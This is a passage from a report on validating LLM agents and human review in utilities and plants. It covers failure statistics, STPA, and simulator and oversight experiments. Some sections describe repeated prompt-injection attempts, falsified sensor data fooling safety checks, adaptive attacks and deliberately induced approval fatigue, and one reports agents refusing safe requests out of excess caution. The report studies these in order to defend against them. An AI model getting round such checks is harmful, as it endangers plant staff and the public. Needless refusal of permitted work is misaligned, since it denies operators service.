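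The trials also have to be independent, which is easier to arrange if the software returns to the same starting state after each use. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh comes fairly close to this, but an agent with a memory does not, because an error it stores during one job can affect later ones. Testers must also notice every failure, including hallucinations that look correct.

Changes to the model are probably the most common practical obstacle. Daniels and Tudor stress that a reliability claim covers only the version tested. If a utility checks ten answers a day and its supplier replaces the model every three months, the utility can complete only about 900 trials of each version. Even with no failures, 900 trials support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 300. A new prompt or a new set of manuals may also change the system enough to require new trials.

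Attackers also break the assumptions, because they choose the inputs most likely to cause a failure and can keep trying. If a prompt injection works 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must pass four stages to complete a dangerous task and that has failed all ten tests at each stage. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record supports a completion probability of at most 1% over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports the same limit over only ten attempts. Both results assume that the agent never does better in deployment than in the tests, and an attacker who learns from each failure could easily violate that assumption.

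### The dispute over software statistics

Daniels and Tudor object to the whole approach. Their example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. By the formula, those hours would have supported a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 per hour. Defenders of the statistics can reply that the test period was unrepresentative because it contained no leap day, but the engineers would have had to know beforehand that leap days mattered.

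In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) defended probabilities as the natural way to express uncertainty. They also clarified that their earlier paper, contrary to a common reading, had set no universal numerical limit on what testing can establish. Cheap simulation had made much longer tests feasible since 1993, but the doubt then shifted to whether the simulator and the method of judging the results could be trusted.

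Daniels and Tudor's complaint that software does not fail randomly is weaker for LLMs, because an LLM's answers to the same question can vary. Their complaints about changing versions and environments are stronger. It is therefore sensible to use the formula to reject claims. For example, a supplier that advertises a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 after 500 test questions cannot have established that rate by testing, whatever the questions were.

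An agent that has already failed in testing needs a different calculation. Li and colleagues calculate when the chance of seeing a new kind of failure in the next session falls below a chosen level. They tested their method on recorded sessions of coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 categories. Getting that chance below 10% with 95% confidence took 3,045 sessions on average, about a hundred times the 30 clean trials that the simple formula gives for a 10% failure rate. With a cheap automated judge and spot checks, they needed only 896 careful labels but 8,943 sessions. These results come from coding agents, not plant equipment, and the figure would be different for an agent with fewer ways to fail.

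### How many errors get past a reviewer

If a model cannot be shown to be reliable enough, the operator can add a check. Suppose an LLM errs in 2% of work orders and a reviewer independently catches 90% of the errors. Then 0.2% of orders go out with an error (2% × 10%). If the reviewer catches only half of the errors because they look plausible, 1% of orders go out with an error, five times as many. These rates are illustrative, and the experiments discussed later measure real ones.

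The value of human review depends on how often the reviewer misses the errors this model actually makes. Reviewers who catch 90% of the obvious mistakes planted in a test may catch only 50% of the model's errors in practice.

Adding reviewers helps less than simple multiplication suggests. Suppose 10,000 work orders contain 200 errors. Of these, 160 are obvious, and every reviewer catches them. The other 40 look plausible, and each reviewer catches half of them. Each reviewer therefore catches 90% of the errors overall.

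| Errors remaining | All errors equally hard to spot | One in five errors plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 200 | 200 |
| After one reviewer | 20 | 20 |
| After two reviewers | 2 | 10 |
| After three reviewers | 0.2 | 5 |

The reviewers in the last column never consult each other, but they miss the same errors because those errors are hard to spot. Littlewood and Strigini made this argument in 1993 about programs that separate teams write for the same task. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already found the effect in an experiment. According to Butler and Finelli, they ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

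Assuming that software versions fail independently can make a system seem far safer than it is. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that run once a second and vote on each result, each failing once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the voted system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Testing for independence doesn't solve the problem, because showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system.

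Diversity can still be worthwhile. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1997 analysis of the same experiment's data, in which three voting versions were on average five to nine times better than one. The gain would be much larger if the versions failed independently.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that redundant agents validate each other's outputs. Two agents built on the same LLM probably share many blind spots, so the second may add little. A check that doesn't depend on the LLM, such as a fixed pressure limit or a separate sensor, is more valuable. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that, for a caregiver robot, joint failures are easier to bound when one safety layer uses a model of the robot's movement that shares nothing with the LLM.

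A simple backup also protects against mistakes in the safety analysis itself. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of 1 in 10 million per flight, while the other 10% have a probability of 1 in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it because the certification might be wrong. If separate evidence guaranteed that even a bad model's accident probability was no higher than 1 in 10,000, the passenger's risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000. A conventional cut-out might limit the risk from a pump in the same way, provided it does not depend on the AI.

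### Why most alarms can be false

An AI system that looks for faults can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a pump has a fault in one of every 1,000 checks. The system detects 95% of faults and wrongly raises an alarm in 2% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks:

- 100 involve a fault, and the system detects 95 of them
- 99,900 involve no fault, and the system raises 1,998 false alarms

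Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms (about 4.5%) are real, so staff would investigate about 21 false alarms for each real one. The fictional operator in the December 2025 guidance wanted false alarms to be "rare", and a supplier could honestly describe a 2% false positive rate that way.

Better detection hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. Catching every fault would raise it only to 4.8%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

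The operator could also require a second, independent check with the same accuracy to confirm each alarm. About 69% of confirmed alarms would then be real, but the two checks together would miss about 10 faults in 100 instead of 5. If hot weather caused errors in both checks, so that the second repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only about 8% of confirmed alarms would be real.

### System Theoretic Process Analysis on a pump

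These calculations represent each check only by its error rate. ASD's ACSC and its partners consider analysing agents component by component insufficient, because risks often come from interactions between components. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed at MIT. Analysts use STPA to find unsafe commands and their causes, including in cases where every component works as designed.

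Suppose an AI system recommends speeds for a pump that supplies water to a district. Control-room staff approve each change, and a conventional controller carries it out. The analysis has four steps.

The analysts first define the losses and hazards. The losses to avoid are illness, injury, interrupted supply and damaged equipment. One hazard is pressure so low that dirty groundwater can leak into the pipes, and another is pressure high enough to burst a main. The analysts turn these hazards into a constraint that pressure must stay between two stated limits.

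In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, which maps who sends commands to whom and what information comes back. The AI advises the staff, the staff instruct the controller, and the controller drives the pump. The drawing shows that the AI, the staff's display and the controller all rely on the same pressure sensor.

**3. Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe. The table shows these for "reduce the pump's speed".

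| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A valve closes downstream, the pump keeps its speed and a main bursts |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | Staff slow the pump while firefighters are drawing water |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff slow the pump before the standby pump has started |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The night-time speed stays in force after morning demand begins |

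**4. Finding out how each could happen.** Suppose the pressure sensor sticks at a high reading. The AI recommends a lower speed, and a member of staff sees the same reading on the display and approves. Both respond sensibly to the information they have, but the real pressure falls until groundwater gets in. A second reviewer looking at the same display would have approved too.

The analysts then write requirements that would prevent the scenario. The controller could refuse the change by enforcing a low-pressure limit based on a second sensor at the far end of the district. In another scenario, staff approve good advice 20 minutes late, after demand has risen, so the analysts might require recommendations to expire after a few minutes.

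The May 2026 guidance also recommends a security version, STPA-Sec, in which the analysts would ask how an attacker could falsify the sensor reading. Analysts use a companion method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), to investigate past incidents.

STPA gives no probabilities, so a utility cannot use it to decide whether to spend more on the stuck sensor or the late approval. It does expose dependencies shared between checks, which make it wrong to multiply their error rates. A utility could reasonably do the analysis first, then calculate using only the checks it finds to be independent.

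### What calculation cannot supply

Both methods need starting figures that must come from elsewhere. Changing the reviewer's catch rate alone changed the result fivefold, and no formula can predict whether a tired planner will catch 90% of errors or 50%. STPA similarly depends on what its analysts know. If none of them knows that firefighters draw from that main, they may leave the dangerous command out of the table.

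Calculation also cannot show that a recommended practice prevents accidents. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what they could claim about a system's dependability after following the practices the standard recommends for a given level. They also found little hard evidence that such practices improve the chances of success. They were writing about conventional software, which engineers had been building and operating for decades.

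## Experiments on models and technical safeguards

Controlled tests can provide some of the error rates needed for calculations. They can also measure a safeguard's effect if researchers run the same model with and without it. The tests described here used question sets or simulators, so the models' errors harmed nobody, but some would have been dangerous in a real plant.

### Knowledge tests and retrieval from documents

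*How Accurate Are Today's Generative AI Models* (2025) reports the Electric Power Research Institute's (EPRI) tests of leading LLMs on power-sector questions that 94 specialists wrote and reviewed. The models answered 83–86% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but accuracy fell by about 27 points when they had to write their own answers. On expert-level written questions, the top models scored 46–71%. The written results are the better guide to practical use because control-room engineers don't have a list of possible answers to choose from. Web search improved scores by only 2–4% and brought a risk of misleading content.

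These scores are probably out of date. E&E News' *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* lists GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet among the models tested, and all three now have successors. EPRI Journal draws advice from the results that should stay useful for longer. It suggests that utilities start with uses where errors are easy to detect and do little damage, and that they check the quality of retrieved sources as well as the model.

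Retrieval from approved documents avoids some of the problems of open web search. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested this kind of retrieval with Gemma 4 31B, which a utility can run on one workstation without a network connection. They used 14 past papers from the fundamentals exam that US reactor operators once took, and kept the official pass mark of 80%. The model alone got 52% of the questions right and passed none of the papers. It still passed none when given passages from the official handbooks. The best configuration, which combined retrieval with further training on worked answers to other exam questions, passed 8 of the 14.

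Some exam questions were reworded training questions, which may have inflated that result. The exam also leaves out emergency procedures and site-specific rules, so a model that passed could still give unsafe advice during an incident.

How a system searches approved documents can greatly affect its accuracy. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents*, tested GPT-4.1 with 200 questions about two chapters of a reactor design's safety analysis report. It answered 81.5% correctly when it chose what to read next based on all the evidence it had collected, but 43.5% when it used the same documents and search tools guided only by the question and its latest results.

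A newer model would probably do better on both counts, but a better score would be little evidence that it avoids the dangerous error in a licensing review, which is accepting a design that breaks a requirement. The correct answer was "yes" for 98% of the questions that called for a judgement, so a model that accepted every design would have done very well on them.

### Programs for industrial controllers

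LLMs can also write programs for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that operate valves, conveyors and other machinery. Automatic checks improve this code by the usual measures. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) cites an early result in which a syntax checker, a compiler and a model checker together raised the success rate from 47% to 72%. In *SemaPLC* (2026), compiling the code brought a 13.4-point gain, and running it brought a 10.4-point gain in how the programs behaved. The checking workflow in *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) raised the share of programs that ran correctly from 75% to 83%, still almost 12 points below the share that compiled.

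A program can run correctly in this sense and still fail in a plant. For example, it might signal a gripper to close, wait a fixed time and then raise the lift. If the gripper closes more slowly than usual, the lift goes up without the part.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) tested AI-written control programs on a simulated plant. It set 100 tasks, ran the programs under 473 combinations of task and operating conditions, and recorded success and safety violations separately. When GPT-5.5 wrote each program in one attempt without tools, it succeeded in 84% of easy cases but only 25% of hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. On hard motion-control tasks, its programs broke a safety constraint in 65% of runs. Violations included prohibited movements and operating a machine without its interlock, and many would have been unsafe on real equipment.

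Kim and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 alone with four published workflows that add checks to the same model. The workflows showed no consistent benefit on hard tasks.

| Workflow, all using GPT-5.5 | Motion control: success | Motion control: safety violation | Material handling: success | Material handling: safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 23% | 73% | 29% | 34% |
| LLM4PLC | 0% | 44% | 24% | 48% |
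| Agents4PLC | 0% | 79% | 16% | 28% |
| AutoPLC | 12.5% | 71% | 31% | 25% |
| SemaPLC | 12.5% | 85% | 10% | 39% |

Each half of the table covers only 15 tasks, and Kim and colleagues had to adapt the workflows to their benchmark. The ranking is therefore uncertain, but one failure helps explain it. A program that had to hand a part to a receiver waited for confirmation of receipt before letting go, but the receiver could not confirm until the program let go. Agents4PLC had generated both the program and the properties used to check it, and both contained the same misunderstanding, so the program passed the check.

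Newer models will probably exceed these success rates soon. GPT-4o, from 2024, succeeded in at most about 10% of easy cases, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 2026, succeeded in more than 95%. An agent that could run its code in the simulator and correct it might also do much better than a model given a single attempt. Operators have good reason to test generated code against a model of the plant, because compilation and self-written checks missed many of the failures in the benchmark.

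### Five ways to check an agent in a chemical plant

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) compared several checks on an LLM agent that responded to faults in a simulated acetone plant. Each of the 20 scenarios involved one to three faults, such as a failed pump or a leaking drum. The agent could change targets, start standby pumps and request a few other operations, but could not bypass the plant's automatic safety functions. Without an agent, the plant shut down in 18 scenarios.

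The researchers tested the agent without a check and then with each of these:

- a second call to the same LLM, which reviewed the proposal
- a simulation of the next 30 minutes
- fixed rules, which required evidence for the action, authority to take it and the right procedure
- the fixed rules plus a simulation

| Check | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Seconds per decision (GPT-5 nano) |
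|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 8 |
| Same LLM reviews | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 20 |
| Simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 118 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 28 |
| Rules plus simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 99 |

*Shutdowns in 20 scenarios, and average decision time.*

For three of the four models, most of the benefit came from having an agent, and the checks changed little. The fixed rules helped Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, perhaps by prompting it to act rather than by blocking bad actions. When a single pump failed, the model did nothing without checks. With the rules, it had to fill in a structured record and received feedback on rejected proposals, and it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Review by the same LLM made this model's results worse, which fits the earlier warning that two copies of a model share blind spots.

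The checks made more difference in another version of the experiment, in which GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. Without checks, the plant shut down 9 times. Checking actions by simulation or fixed rules cut this to 5, while review by the same LLM raised it to 11. In one scenario a drum was leaking, and the unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level. This drained the drum faster, and the plant shut down after about 23 minutes instead of 46. With the simulation check, the agent instead reduced throughput and kept the plant running until the leak ended.

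The safety functions worked throughout, so a shutdown here means lost production and an extra demand on the protection system. On a plant with weaker protection, draining a leaking drum could have damaged equipment or hurt someone.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once, so a difference of one or two shutdowns may be due to chance. The models are small and date from 2023 to 2025, so they are a poor guide to the best current agents, though not to what a plant might run on its own hardware. Every configuration used the same restricted commands, so the experiment did not measure the restriction's effect.

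Other designs restrict the LLM further. In *WaterAdmin* (2026), the LLM interprets the situation in a simulated water network while a separate optimiser sets the pumps and valves. In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), the LLM can propose only how much water to drain and for how long, and the system evaluates each proposal before using it.

### Checks that rely on the agent's own data

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) reports that most published grid agents lack an explicit step for verifying their proposals. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, built such a step for a small simulated grid. It predicts the effect of each command and blocks any that would overload a line or cut off part of the network. A random generator, standing in for a manipulated LLM, produced 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials. The simulation check blocked all of them and no safe ones. A text filter let through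 210, and a check of the commands' format let through all 421 because Rafy had formatted every unsafe command correctly.

The perfect score overstates the check's reliability because Rafy used the check's own grid model to decide which commands were unsafe. The check accepted 30% of unsafe commands when the real lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed, and 5.6% when load readings were wrong by up to 20%.

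In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) examined this weakness in more depth. The task was to decide whether solar installations on a simulated local grid could export more power without pushing the voltage above its limit. In one condition, an attacker falsified the solar installations' data. In another, the utility's records listed an installation on the wrong one of the three circuits, or phases, that carry the power. The ordinary check combined a physics simulation with a standard test for bad data.

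| Check | Unsafe requests approved: falsified data | Unsafe requests approved: wrong phase | Safe requests refused: correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and bad-data test | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Simulation, bad-data test and four independent meter readings | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| The same, plus a small trial step | 3% | 12% | 22% |

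With correct data, the ordinary check approved only 3% of unsafe requests. It failed under attack because it relied on the same false information about the grid as whoever made the request. The stuck pressure sensor in the earlier pump analysis caused the same problem on a smaller scale.

A wider safety margin is a poor remedy, because the 1% margin refused every safe request and still approved more than a fifth of the unsafe ones. Readings from customers' meters, which the attacker did not control, worked far better. They helped less with the wrong-phase error because the meters' records had the same wrong labels. A trial step, in which the utility makes part of the change and compares the result with the prediction, caught some of what the readings missed.

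Xia chose requests close to the voltage limit, so a real utility would probably refuse fewer than 22% of safe requests. The results do not depend on which model makes the request, so better LLMs will not make them obsolete.

### Agents that check for themselves

Xia then gave the decision to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 in November 2026. The models read independent meters in at least 89% of cases without being told to, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with falsified data caused a violation. By comparison, a simple script that trusted the grid estimate approved every unsafe request when the data were false.

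Nothing enforced this good behaviour, and it sometimes broke down. When the input included deliberately misleading text, Haiku approved two unsafe requests and Sonnet one. Wrong phase records led to four violations by Haiku and one by Sonnet in 23 unsafe requests each. When the checking rules were added to the prompt, violations with wrong records fell to one for Haiku but rose to four for Sonnet and from none to two for Opus. These numbers are too small to tell whether the instructions made any difference.

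An enforced check outside the agent removed seven of these eight violations and added none. It reduced the safe solar export that the agents allowed by at most 4 percentage points. The agents' own caution blocked far more safe export. With correct data, they allowed only 68–76% of the safe export requested, whereas the simple script with the enforced check allowed 96%.

In a further experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the same check as a tool. The models used it in at least 93% of cases even when it was optional, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Nearly all the remaining violations followed approvals that the check had wrongly verified. For the script that never used the tool, enforcement prevented all 72 violations but also stopped every safe export. An operator therefore needs an enforced check in case the agent is careless or manipulated, but with a careful agent the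 quality of the check matters more than whether its use is compulsory.

### Why validating agent security is "nearly impossible"

ASD's ACSC and its partners write in the May 2026 guidance that gaps in existing evaluations make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". Apart from the problems with wording and test-aware agents mentioned earlier, results vary between scenarios and the tests only partly reproduce real conditions, so a serious weakness can go unnoticed.

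The chemical plant experiment shows how unstable a result can be. Having GPT-5 nano review its own proposals raised shutdowns from 9 to 11 in one version and lowered them from 7 to 6 in the other. The versions differed in when the agent acted, how the system diagnosed faults and how it explained rejections. A supplier could change any of these in a routine update, and an operator who had seen only one set of results might misjudge the safeguard.

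The scoring may be faulty too. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) gives agents 41 kinds of engineering task and uses a program to recompute the physics of each answer. The strongest agents scored close to the maximum on these compact tasks, which leaves little room to compare them. Running the agents also exposed a bug in the scoring program that its consistency checks had missed. Trashchenkov recommends treating a task that every agent fails as a sign that the test may be wrong.

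Attackers make validation even harder. Published defences against prompt injection and other manipulated inputs generally do worse once testers adapt to them. In Xia's study of falsified grid data, this adaptation raised unsafe approvals by the strongest check from 11% to 20% on a fresh set of cases.

Certifying an agent as secure with present methods can therefore fairly be called "nearly impossible". Finding particular weaknesses is much easier, and ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend evaluations for that purpose.

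### What simulators leave out

Simulated equipment ages only if someone programs it to. Vyas and Mercangöz included a valve that gradually lost capacity in their acetone plant, but left out flooding in the distillation column and detailed pump behaviour. The plant in Kim and colleagues' benchmark has no contact forces, so worn gripper pads cannot cause a dropped part. Rafy's lines with 20% less capacity give some idea of how much such differences between simulated and real equipment could matter.

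Simulators can also supply information that a real plant lacks. The simulation check in the acetone plant started from an exact copy of the plant's state, whereas a real control room may have broken sensors and unmeasured quantities. Xia's grid is more realistic because its readings are noisy and its load forecasts are rough. Researchers cannot easily close this gap with real data because power companies' operational data are confidential (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *PowerBench*). A utility can at least replay its own past incidents during the staged testing that the December 2025 guidance recommends.

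Vyas and Mercangöz also left response time out of their test by pausing the plant while the agent and the simulation check worked. After one type of pump failure, the plant would shut down in about seven minutes if nobody intervened. Detecting that fault took up to two minutes in a separate test, and a decision by Mistral 7B with the simulation check took almost seven more minutes on average. On a running plant, the decision would usually have come too late. Faster hardware would help, but an operator also needs a rule for when to stop waiting. The design in *From Detection to Action* (2026) hands control to the safety system if the agents have not found a safe plan in time.

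None of these simulator experiments includes staff under pressure. The acetone plant's "shift operator" is a software routine that requests resets every five minutes after the faults end. Xia's check sends refused requests to a person, but the experiment does not cover what that person does next. If many refusals proved unnecessary, a busy engineer might start overriding them out of habit, including correct ones.

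## Experiments on people who check AI output

The simulator experiments stopped at the point where a person takes over from the machine. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over routine work and leaves people the rare, difficult cases, for which they are out of practice. Someone who takes over a plant needs manual skill to steady the process and knowledge to diagnose the fault. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced staff changed a setting smoothly with few actions, while beginners made the output swing around the target. Skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who only watches may perform like a beginner. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people also need time to switch from monitoring to controlling.

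Comparing experts with beginners doesn't show how quickly experts lose skill, and the experiments below are far too short to measure it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom felt their coding skills getting "rusty" because they generated everything with AI. That is only an anecdote about programming, so how quickly control-room staff lose skill is still a guess. There is much better evidence on whether people who monitor an AI system notice its mistakes.

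### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received error-free advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with the error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the doctors did equally well on the three cases without errors, the flawed advice lowered their scores on the other three by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT,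 so the drop may have been larger among those who read the advice.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. A simulation with 223 health professionals suggests that it can be. As *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises it, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below the level people reached unaided, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. (The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.)

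Experience helps people check AI output, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

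| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions may not have caused all of these errors, since doctors sometimes make the same mistake as an AI system without seeing its answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared doctors who saw an AI system's diagnosis during the consultation with doctors for whom the system ran hidden in the background. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its diagnosis gave the same wrong answer in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who had not seen it. The difference was not statistically significant.

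Much of the agreement with a wrong AI may therefore come from cases that are hard for everyone. Whether the doctor copied the error or reached it independently makes no difference to the patient, but it affects estimates of how many errors layered checks will miss. Those estimates depend on whether the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's.

People have some ability to tell good advice from bad. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that participants agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with correct ones, and that experts were less likely than others to follow the wrong ones.

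### From hospitals to control rooms

Comparable evidence from control rooms is limited. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a careful test of a neural network that advises power-grid staff on equipment failures. The researchers measured heart rate, performance, workload and trust, but with only one pilot participant.

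Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, ran a much larger experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Their 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students, in four groups of 23. Each group had one more kind of support than the one before:

- ordinary alarms and paper procedures
- alarm rationalisation, which filters out alarms that are not critical
- procedures on the screen
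- an AI system that detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and gave a shortened procedure

In the two simpler scenarios, both faults in the tank's nitrogen supply, the AI group reacted faster and restored the pressure sooner than the group with on-screen procedures. The third scenario was an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than people can deal with them, and participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping a reactor from overheating. The AI group acknowledged more alarms, but its error rate was not significantly lower.

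Filtering the alarms seemed to help in the flood, the scenario where staff most needed it. Fewer participants in the group with the filter let the reactor reach its upper temperature alarm than in the group without it, but the group with the filter set the cooling less accurately. Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between these groups, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The AI did not clearly add any benefit beyond filtering, which is an older and simpler technique.

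The experiment tested whether AI support is useful, and none of its scenarios involved deliberately wrong advice. Operators therefore have to extrapolate from medicine and other fields to judge how well people catch AI errors. The tendency to defer to a machine almost certainly carries over, since flight-simulator experiments also found it, but the size of the effect probably differs.

The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12 minutes per case, and the cases did not change while they thought. Control-room staff could do worse, because a plant keeps running while they decide and an alarm flood leaves much less time to question advice. They could also do better where they can check the advice against a second instrument, because people defer to AI more when its output is difficult to verify.

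The experiments also contained far more errors than an operator would accept from a real tool. Errors appeared in 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and in half of the cases in Pakistan. People who see that many mistakes may well become suspicious, but someone who sees one wrong recommendation after three months without any may not. An operator that expects its staff to catch the same share of errors as people did in these trials could easily be too optimistic.

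### People who check AI agents

Programming is convenient for testing oversight because researchers can establish whether the code works. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail. In the rest, it contained a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

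Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review worked. Time spent was a better one. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 where they did not, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

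A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall performance was about the same before and after seeing a failure. But if even part of this effect is real, it is a problem for a planner who approves dozens of correct work orders between errors.

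In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers that an agent had found on the web. Half of the answers were wrong. With the usual display, a long log of steps and screenshots, participants judged 73% of all answers correctly. The averages imply that they caught only 13 of the 24 wrong answers, little better than chance. Their overall score was higher because they accepted nearly all the correct ones. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

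Both experiments gave people time to look at each result. In daily use, agents can ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests, which is known as approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt left out information the user needed. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports can't show how often approval works, because they cover only cases where something went wrong.

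According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it deliberately.

### Which remedies helped

Researchers have tested several ways to make people better at reviewing AI output. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells with help from an AI that misled them on one kind of sample. Some were told that the AI was 80% correct, some that it was 20% wrong, and some were told nothing about its accuracy.

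*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour.

Two further experiments tested explanations. In the first, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians received predictions from a systematically biased model, with or without an explanation. In the second, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared an AI agent's usual log with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

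| Remedy | Without it | With it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "80% correct" label | Errors on 29% of misleading items | 20% | *Warning people about the risk of AI error* |
| "20% wrong" label | Errors on 29% of misleading items | 13% | *Warning people about the risk of AI error* |
| General accuracy plus a rating for each case | Advice alone | Score 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9) | *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* |
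| Explanation of a biased prediction | 61.7% accuracy | 63.9%; not significant | AuntMinnieEurope |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 13 of 24 wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |

The simplest remedy, describing the AI as "20% wrong" instead of "80% correct", worked best. Both phrases state the same fact, but people who heard the first made fewer errors, and they did no worse when the AI was right. Sorting cells is much simpler than running a plant, so the effect may be smaller in a control room. The change would be very easy to try there if the operator knows the error rate.

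A warning can lower trust so much that people reject good advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people with very low trust in an AI assistant rejected good advice most often, while very high trust led people to accept bad advice. Rating each case avoids this problem in principle, because it directs suspicion to particular answers. But the ratings in the medical trial were averages from three LLMs of different families. If all three miss the same error, the wrong answer will be rated green, and the doctor may trust it more than they would have without a rating. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the ratings together, so it can't show which of them helped.

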